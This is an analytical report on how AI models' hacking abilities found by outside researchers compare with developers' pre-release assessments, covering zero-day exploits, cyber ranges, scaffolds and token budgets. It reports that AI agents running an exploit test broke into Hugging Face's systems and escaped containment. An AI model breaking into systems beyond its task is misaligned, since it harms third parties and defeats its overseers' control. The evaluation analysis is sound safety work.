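The released model was nearly as good at working out what a patch had fixed and triggering the flaw, but it was worse at turning a crash into an exploit. On Windows, Opus 4.8 came close several times and built most of the necessary pieces, but it couldn't combine them.

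The samples are small. If the two models were equally good, a gap as wide as the one in Firefox exploits would still appear about one time in 17, counting each patch as a separate trial. A gap as wide as the one on Windows would appear less than one time in 250.

Mythos Preview was also more consistent than Opus 4.8. In a further test with 50 attempts per flaw, it crashed the old Firefox engine every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues point out that Mozilla had published the relevant repair 18 days before the repaired browser came out. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14.

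Anthropic had switched off its safeguards for all the models, so an ordinary customer of Opus 4.8 would have met refusals that the study did not. But the study probably understates what the released models could do, because each Firefox attempt stopped at three million tokens and each model had three attempts per flaw. Heelan and Hacktron had each spent many times as much on a single exploit. Opus 4.8 scored 2 and 0 working alone on a small budget, and someone with more money or expertise could probably have got more from it.

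### Thirty-nine flaws in Windows

Meanwhile, academics were still finding zero-days in important software with models on sale. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, describe 39 that they reported to Microsoft, 31 in Windows services and 8 in kernel drivers. Microsoft has given 23 of them CVEs and paid $203,000 in rewards. (It marked one of the 39 as a duplicate.)

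Many Windows services run with high privileges and accept requests from low-privilege programs. Two requests that arrive together can cause a use-after-free, much as in the ksmbd logoff flaw. Lee and colleagues built a scaffold called SLYP to look for such mistakes without source code. It gives a model tools to read reconstructed code and find out how to start each service. It can also run test programs under a debugger on a real copy of Windows.

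The researchers tested SLYP on 20 components with 379 functions that a user could reach; 64 of those functions were vulnerable. With either GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6, SLYP found all 64 and raised no more than four false alarms. OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, Codex, found 61, and Claude Code found 49 with 17 false alarms. The best conventional analysis program found 35 and raised 216 false alarms.

Two choices by Lee and colleagues make the perfect score less impressive. They compiled the list of 64 flaws from those these same agents had reported and some that other researchers had already published, so it leaves out any flaw that everyone had missed. They also counted each agent's best run out of three on each component.

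In the second half of the experiment, the agents had to prove the flaw in each of 40 cases by crashing the service. Codex and Claude Code, in their basic form, proved none. When the researchers let them compile and run their test programs, each proved 13. With all of SLYP's tools, they proved 22 and 26, almost the same as SLYP itself. The models already had most of the ability but needed a way to test their ideas, as Google's Naptime researchers had found two years earlier.

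It is harder to tell which model found the 39 zero-days. Fifteen of the 23 CVEs have 2025 numbers, so the group must have found those flaws before GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 was released. At most, the other eight and some of the flaws without CVE numbers can be compared with the launch assessments of those two models. OpenAI was already applying its High safeguards to GPT-5.4, and finding flaws of this kind with a specialist's scaffold is well within the capabilities that level anticipates.

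Without such a scaffold, results were often poor. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) asked six general-purpose models whether individual functions were vulnerable. The models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the safe functions. The models also tested five web applications with 118 known flaws, without access to the source code. They found 4% to 8% of the flaws when simply told to test the site, and 10% to 19% when given professional testing tools.

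Dahiya and colleagues build specialised security models, and their own model had the fewest false alarms, so they have an interest in the result. GPT-5.4 also refused to continue in two or three runs out of five, which lowers its score even though a refusal doesn't show a lack of skill. Still, the false-alarm rates fit what Fort found on the repaired FreeBSD function.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

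OpenAI had treated its strongest models as High since February, up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it gave notice that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, which it later sold as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the day before, based on tests from the preceding few days. In September, it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and gave the evidence.

OpenAI reported that during the test on recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra found two zero-days that nobody had planted and used them in an exploit. In the expert-led tests, it built an attack on a hardened browser that started when the browser opened a file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. Outsiders had published results of this kind about earlier models months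 after launch, but OpenAI had these before release.

The evidence doesn't perfectly match the threshold's wording. The first route to Critical requires zero-day exploits across "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The two companies may have defined "hardened" differently or allowed different amounts of effort. Either way, OpenAI rated its model at least as highly as its outside tester's results required, the opposite of what critics had complained about.

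Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had already paused some training for two weeks after agents running one of its exploit-writing tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. An independent researcher with an ordinary account would therefore get much less help from Astra than OpenAI's testers had.

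### The UK institute's hardest network

The best outside test of the Critical rating came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that gets access to models with their safeguards disabled. Models had improved quickly on its cyber ranges that year. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported at the time that the model still couldn't reliably attack hardened networks by itself. The stronger version of Mythos Preview later completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it by then.

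AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, as a company network whose security design had been reviewed. Unlike most ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find an attack path that the builders did not know about. The test therefore includes some of the searching that capture-the-flag challenges leave out.

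AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Given its 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network was very likely above 75%.

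The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which is what Heelan paid in January for one exploit against a small interpreter.

The network was easier than a real one because nobody was monitoring it, so the models didn't have to avoid detection, and because a mistake in the set-up gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. The mistake probably doesn't explain the result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed and may have had the same extra access.

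AISI thought the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It bears mainly on the second route to that rating, new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, while OpenAI's September evidence had been mostly about the first. The results also closely match OpenAI's ratings, since the model rated High failed every time and the two rated Critical never failed. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations needed to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

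AISI tested the models with safeguards disabled, so these results don't show what a customer could do with the product on sale. But users can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. In 2025, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on hacking tests. It later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that this did not predict whether downloadable models would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

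Vulnerabilities that outside researchers find with the newest models will take longer to appear. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for only about two weeks when AISI published, and researchers normally wait for a fix before they publish. The same applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. There is no threshold verdict for that model, so later finds can be compared only with the test results Anthropic published at launch.

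## Why outside findings and pre-release assessments differed

People outside the companies often got more from released models than readers would have expected from the developers' launch documents. The table compares nine of the main results with what the developer had published. Google's Big Sleep team found the SQLite flaw, so that row is in-house evidence. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards that customers get.

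| Model | Launch | Developer's account | Later result | Time between | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | None of its own. OpenAI had called the original GPT-4 no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws | Exploited 13 of 15 published flaws | 5 months | Researchers supplied tools, web search and a description of each flaw |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Spring 2024 | Little better than guessing at spotting flawed functions | Zero-day in SQLite | About 6 months | The team built the tools and chose the code changes to start from |
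| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Zero-day in the Linux kernel | 5 weeks | Sean Heelan chose the code and the type of flaw, and read the reports |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below High | 22 zero-days in a search of 431 programs | Not published | Researchers sorted the crashes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High, with later models expected to reach it soon | New flaws in React | 3 weeks | An engineer chose the target and supplied the method |
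| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | No "catastrophically risky capabilities", and no cyber threshold to reach | Exploits in 4 of 6 QuickJS scenarios | 2 months | Heelan supplied the flaw and an automatic check |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | No "plausible chance" of reaching High | Exploits in 6 of 6 QuickJS scenarios | 5 weeks | As for Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Had "saturated" Anthropic's tests, with no cyber threshold to reach | Exploit chain against the outdated Chrome inside Discord | 1 to 4 months | About 20 hours of expert guidance |
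| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | Took over AISI's hardest simulated network in 12 of 12 runs | 2 weeks | None |

Five of the nine results came within about two months of launch. That is probably too soon for years of practice or a new generation of tools to explain them, so the developers could have got similar results before release.

### Five possible explanations

Developers may have tested models on different tasks from the ones outside researchers tried. Gemini 1.5 Pro is the clearest example because the testers and the bug hunters both worked at Google and used the same model. The testers asked it to classify single functions, while the Big Sleep team let it run the program and learn from its errors. The second approach revealed a skill that the testers' questions had not.

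Newer models have shown a similar gap between vulnerability research and multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 80% on vulnerability research but completed none of the scenarios that required a multi-stage attack on a network. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* describes the model as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High capability level. Someone who only wants to find flaws in source code does not need a model that can carry out multi-stage attacks.

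Outsiders may also have made more attempts. Heelan found the new Linux flaw in a set of 100 runs, while OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* bases o3's capture-the-flag scores on 12 attempts, drawn from 16 runs of each challenge. Twelve was an ordinary number for pre-release tests, as *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 attempts for Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10 for the British and American government institutes' tests of OpenAI's o1.

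Twelve attempts would probably have missed the new flaw, so the larger number of attempts explains that find. But the ability to find such flaws was missing from OpenAI's system card because the card included no test on real source code, and more attempts at puzzles would not have made up for that.

Better tools and expert guidance appear to explain the React case. Andrew MacPherson found new flaws with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only after he had it experiment on a local copy of React. He used the same model throughout, so the change of method probably made the difference, although nobody has published how many attempts he made with each method.

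A user's expertise may matter less with newer models. The research organisation RAND had given people the leading chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours to solve a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Even participants with some security background almost never solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

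RAND used newer models and also switched to Claude Code, which could run commands itself. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the tools. Still, the result shows that by April 2026 a beginner who could install Claude Code needed no expert for challenges of this kind.

Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates a different explanation, which is that the developer judged likely harm rather than whether the model had a skill. Anthropic asked about catastrophe and Heelan asked about exploits for a small interpreter, so readers can infer little about one answer from the other.

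A developer's rating can also be higher than the skill anyone has shown the model to have. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes OpenAI's High rating as "a conservative deployment posture" that warning tests may trigger when they indicate that a model could help scale up cyber operations.

Finally, the developer may have assessed a different version. This explains much of the difference in the GPT-4 case, since OpenAI's experts tested the original model and Daniel Kang's group in Illinois almost certainly used GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Mythos Preview gives a better measure of how much the version matters. AISI first tested an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through the model's development, and later received a newer one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones, the simulated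 company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint had been very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, so anyone who relied on the first test would have missed most of Mythos Preview's lead.

OpenAI guarded against relying on assessments of an outdated version of o3 by testing the model throughout training and repeating the automated tests on the versions it was considering for launch. Human experts' work is harder to repeat in the last days before a release, so their conclusions are more likely to describe an older version.

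### Which findings contradict a verdict

None of the nine results contradicts a developer's conclusion that its model was below a threshold. For o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's High level required more automation than any outsider demonstrated. No cyber threshold applied to Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Gemini 1.5 Pro's discovery fell far short of the severe attacks in Google DeepMind's definitions. AISI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra supports OpenAI's Critical rating.

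Two findings conflict with statements OpenAI made alongside its verdicts. GPT-5.2's QuickJS exploits are hard to reconcile with the claim that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High. In June 2024, a team of GPT-4 Turbo agents outperformed two well-known security tools, which conflicts with OpenAI's statement in February 2024 that its models added little for malicious hackers.

Outside findings that are consistent with a developer's verdict are still weak evidence that its tests measured the model accurately. The thresholds were so far above what the models had shown that a developer could have underestimated a model severalfold and still published a correct verdict. To learn how large such errors might be, researchers have to give the same model more time, better tools or further training and measure how much its score changes.

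### How far scores rise with more effort

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and Irregular tested this directly. Each ran older models and models released in November 2025 on a set of private hacking tasks, with much larger budgets than testers usually allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both let the models summarise their earlier work to avoid running out of context.

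Newer models gained more from the larger token budget than older ones did. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average run cost around $10, and the most expensive cost under $60. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

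Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the budget. A developer trying to establish the most its model can do therefore can't rely on a test that stops while success is still rising. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold. That increase requires a gain of only about five points per doubling.

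A later AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covered more models. It tested ten, from o3 to Mythos Preview, on 71 capture-the-flag challenges. Each model had five attempts per challenge at up to 50 million tokens, and it could keep submitting answers until it got one right. All ten were still improving at the limit, but the threshold was low, since a model's score only had to be rising by one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. It is more informative that newer models reached harder challenges and solved them more reliably.

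Larger budgets may improve performance on hacking more than on other tasks. In the same study, exceeding the usual maximum budget on two software-engineering tests raised scores by only 0.3 and 1.3 points. AISI also notes that results from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, suggest that the gains may not continue for all software work. But the software tests already had large budgets, so part of the difference is probably because the budgets for hacking tests were too small.

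Larger token budgets also help models carry out whole attacks. In a separate study, AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular skill from the operator. The choice of model mattered even more. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the company network, while Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, completed 9.8.

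The token budget also limits how long a task a model can finish. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, even when it counts only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated that with 2 million tokens GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the Lyptus work, adds that the figure for GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the firm reran the model's failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Some of that rise may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget, because the firm did not rerun the tasks the model had completed.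 Even 50 million tokens is only about 2% of the 2.3 billion that Hacktron used for its Discord exploit.

Scaffolds can change scores just as much. Google's Naptime project in 2024 still has the largest measured effects on hacking, but researchers have found similar sensitivity in other tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on a software repair test with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on general assistant tasks, changing the scaffold moved one model's score by at least 10 points. The gap didn't reliably shrink in more capable models, so developers can't assume that a better model will need less help to show its ability.

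Changes to a test's set-up can also make scores from successive launches incomparable. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used one version of its capture-the-flag test for o3 and earlier models and a reworked version from GPT-5 onwards. This is probably why GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, when o3 had scored 59% on the professional challenges in April. Compared directly, the two scores would suggest that OpenAI's models were getting worse at hacking.

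Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, studied what an attacker could do by altering the agent itself. They used a mid-sized model that anyone can download and 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the puzzles in single attempts. With eight hours on one high-end AI chip, costing less than $36, they could raise that to above 80% without giving the agent outside help.

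The model did best when it read the record of its last failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions before trying again. This worked better than simply repeating the attempt, though some of the 40% comes from comparing one attempt with several. Wei and colleagues also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs, which improved its results on puzzles it had not seen. Too much of this training made its answers less varied, so extra attempts helped less. None of the developers' launch tests that Wei and colleagues reviewed included self-training or let the model revise its own instructions.

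These gains apply best when an attacker can start over, which is harder at a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues expect an attacker on a live network to depend more on preparing the agent beforehand. Nearly all the outside results in the table came from private copies or simulations, where a failed attempt only used up tokens, so they are a poor guide to how the same models would do against defenders who notice the attack.

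### What testers have admitted

Developers rarely admit misjudgements plainly. Anthropic has done so most clearly, acknowledging that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques and that Opus 4.6 showed some abilities sooner than expected. It has also revised Opus 4.6's score on CyberGym, which it reported as about 67% at launch. Epoch AI reports that the system card for the later Opus 4.7 lists the same model at 74%. The model had not changed, so the difference must come from how Anthropic ran or scored the test.

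OpenAI has mostly warned in general terms that its results are lower bounds. It was more specific about a possible overestimate in its precautionary High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Independent testers have also underestimated models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which means growing almost sixfold in a year rather than nearly tripling. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI has no product to sell and tests models without their safeguards, so commercial pressure can't be the whole reason that people underestimate models.

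Sometimes the test is too easy. AISI limits its task-length measurements to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a meaningful length. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford review's statement that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Irregular released a harder set of tests in late June 2026.

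### The searches nobody hears about

All the outside evidence is biased toward successes, and better testing can't remove that bias. A researcher who finds a zero-day gets a CVE, perhaps a reward, and readers for a blog post, but one who spends a weekend and $200 on the Linux kernel and finds nothing usually doesn't publish the result.

Suppose 200 people each try a new model on some important program, and each has a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw. (The numbers are invented.) There is an 87% chance that at least one of them succeeds. The public then hears, correctly, that the model can find serious flaws in important software, but doesn't hear that an average of 99 out of 100 attempts fail.

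Few reports of new flaws in real software include the number of failures, and the reports on SQLite, React and OpenSSL do not. But Heelan counted o3's misses and false positives as well as its successes, and the CyberGym researchers stated how many programs they searched.

Reporting the cost per success, a measure AISI and Irregular favour, would help. It divides the cost of all attempts by the number that worked, and it can change the impression a finding makes. For instance, the cheap run in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw was one of about a thousand. Readers can calculate the cost per success only if the failed runs are published.

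The bias also affects which cases this history includes. Surprising findings get attention, while an outsider who tests a model and gets roughly what the developer reported has little to announce. The nine cases therefore show that developers have underestimated their models, and roughly by how much, but not how often.

Some successes also go unreported, because criminals and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep working exploits secret. The public record probably overstates what an ordinary user could do with a released model and understates what a skilled, well-funded attacker could do.

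### Two readings of the record

These cases can be read as a warning that a model could cross a dangerous threshold without its developer noticing. The warning holds even if every past verdict was correct. A pre-release test shows that a model can do at least what it did in the test, but developers have used such tests to support claims about the most it can do. This error was harmless while models were far below the thresholds, but near a threshold it could determine whether a company adds safeguards before release.

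Outside researchers may not correct an error in a pre-release assessment in time. Their findings arrive weeks or months after launch, when nobody can withdraw copies of the model that people have already downloaded. A model can also be much more capable than the one before it, as AISI found when it went from testing GPT-5.6 Sol to testing GPT-6 Astra.

A developer may also face danger from a model before releasing it, when outsiders can't use the model to discover its abilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and one of the models involved was an unreleased internal one. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems.

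On the opposite reading, release worked as an early warning. Models improved at hacking in stages, most of which the public could watch. o3 only rarely found its Linux flaw and had shown no ability to exploit it. Models wrote exploits for a small interpreter before they could reliably attack a current browser. At each stage, maintainers fixed real flaws and learned how to handle AI-written reports, and academics built tests that the developers later adopted. Thousands of users tried the models on more programs, and with more methods, than any company could have.

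Epoch AI's account of the Hugging Face break-in supports part of this argument. Epoch AI argues that public benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect such an attack from the leading models with their safeguards off. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices during Irregular's tests. On this view, outside measurement had worked, but OpenAI's agents still escaped even though the company had much of the same evidence, so knowing about an ability was not enough to contain it.

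If launch tests had missed dangerous abilities all along, older models should improve enormously when rerun with today's budgets. AISI and Irregular reran some, and the older models gained less than the new ones. Better tools had revealed considerable hidden skill in GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but nothing close to a threshold. The case for early release therefore fits the models of 2024 and most of 2025 quite well. The warning that launch tests can miss dangerous abilities applies with more force to models released since November 2025, which can do much better with a larger budget and are closer to the thresholds.

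Evidence about real attacks would help more, especially evidence of whether, before fixes reached users, attackers exploited flaws that models had found. Little of this evidence is public. Epoch AI expects that the strongest models have so far mainly helped defenders, and cites the large rise in serious vulnerabilities that companies have disclosed and repaired. Those counts leave out any flaws that attackers found and kept to themselves. Much of the rise came after Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted access to their strongest models, so it is better evidence for giving defenders access first than for releasing models to everyone at once.

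Defenders' head start lasts only until models that anyone can download catch up. Epoch AI cites estimates from AISI and Irregular that one such model, GLM 5.2, falls between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Those two models came out four to seven months before it. If that gap holds, defenders have about half a year to find the flaws a new model can exploit and get fixes installed on people's machines.
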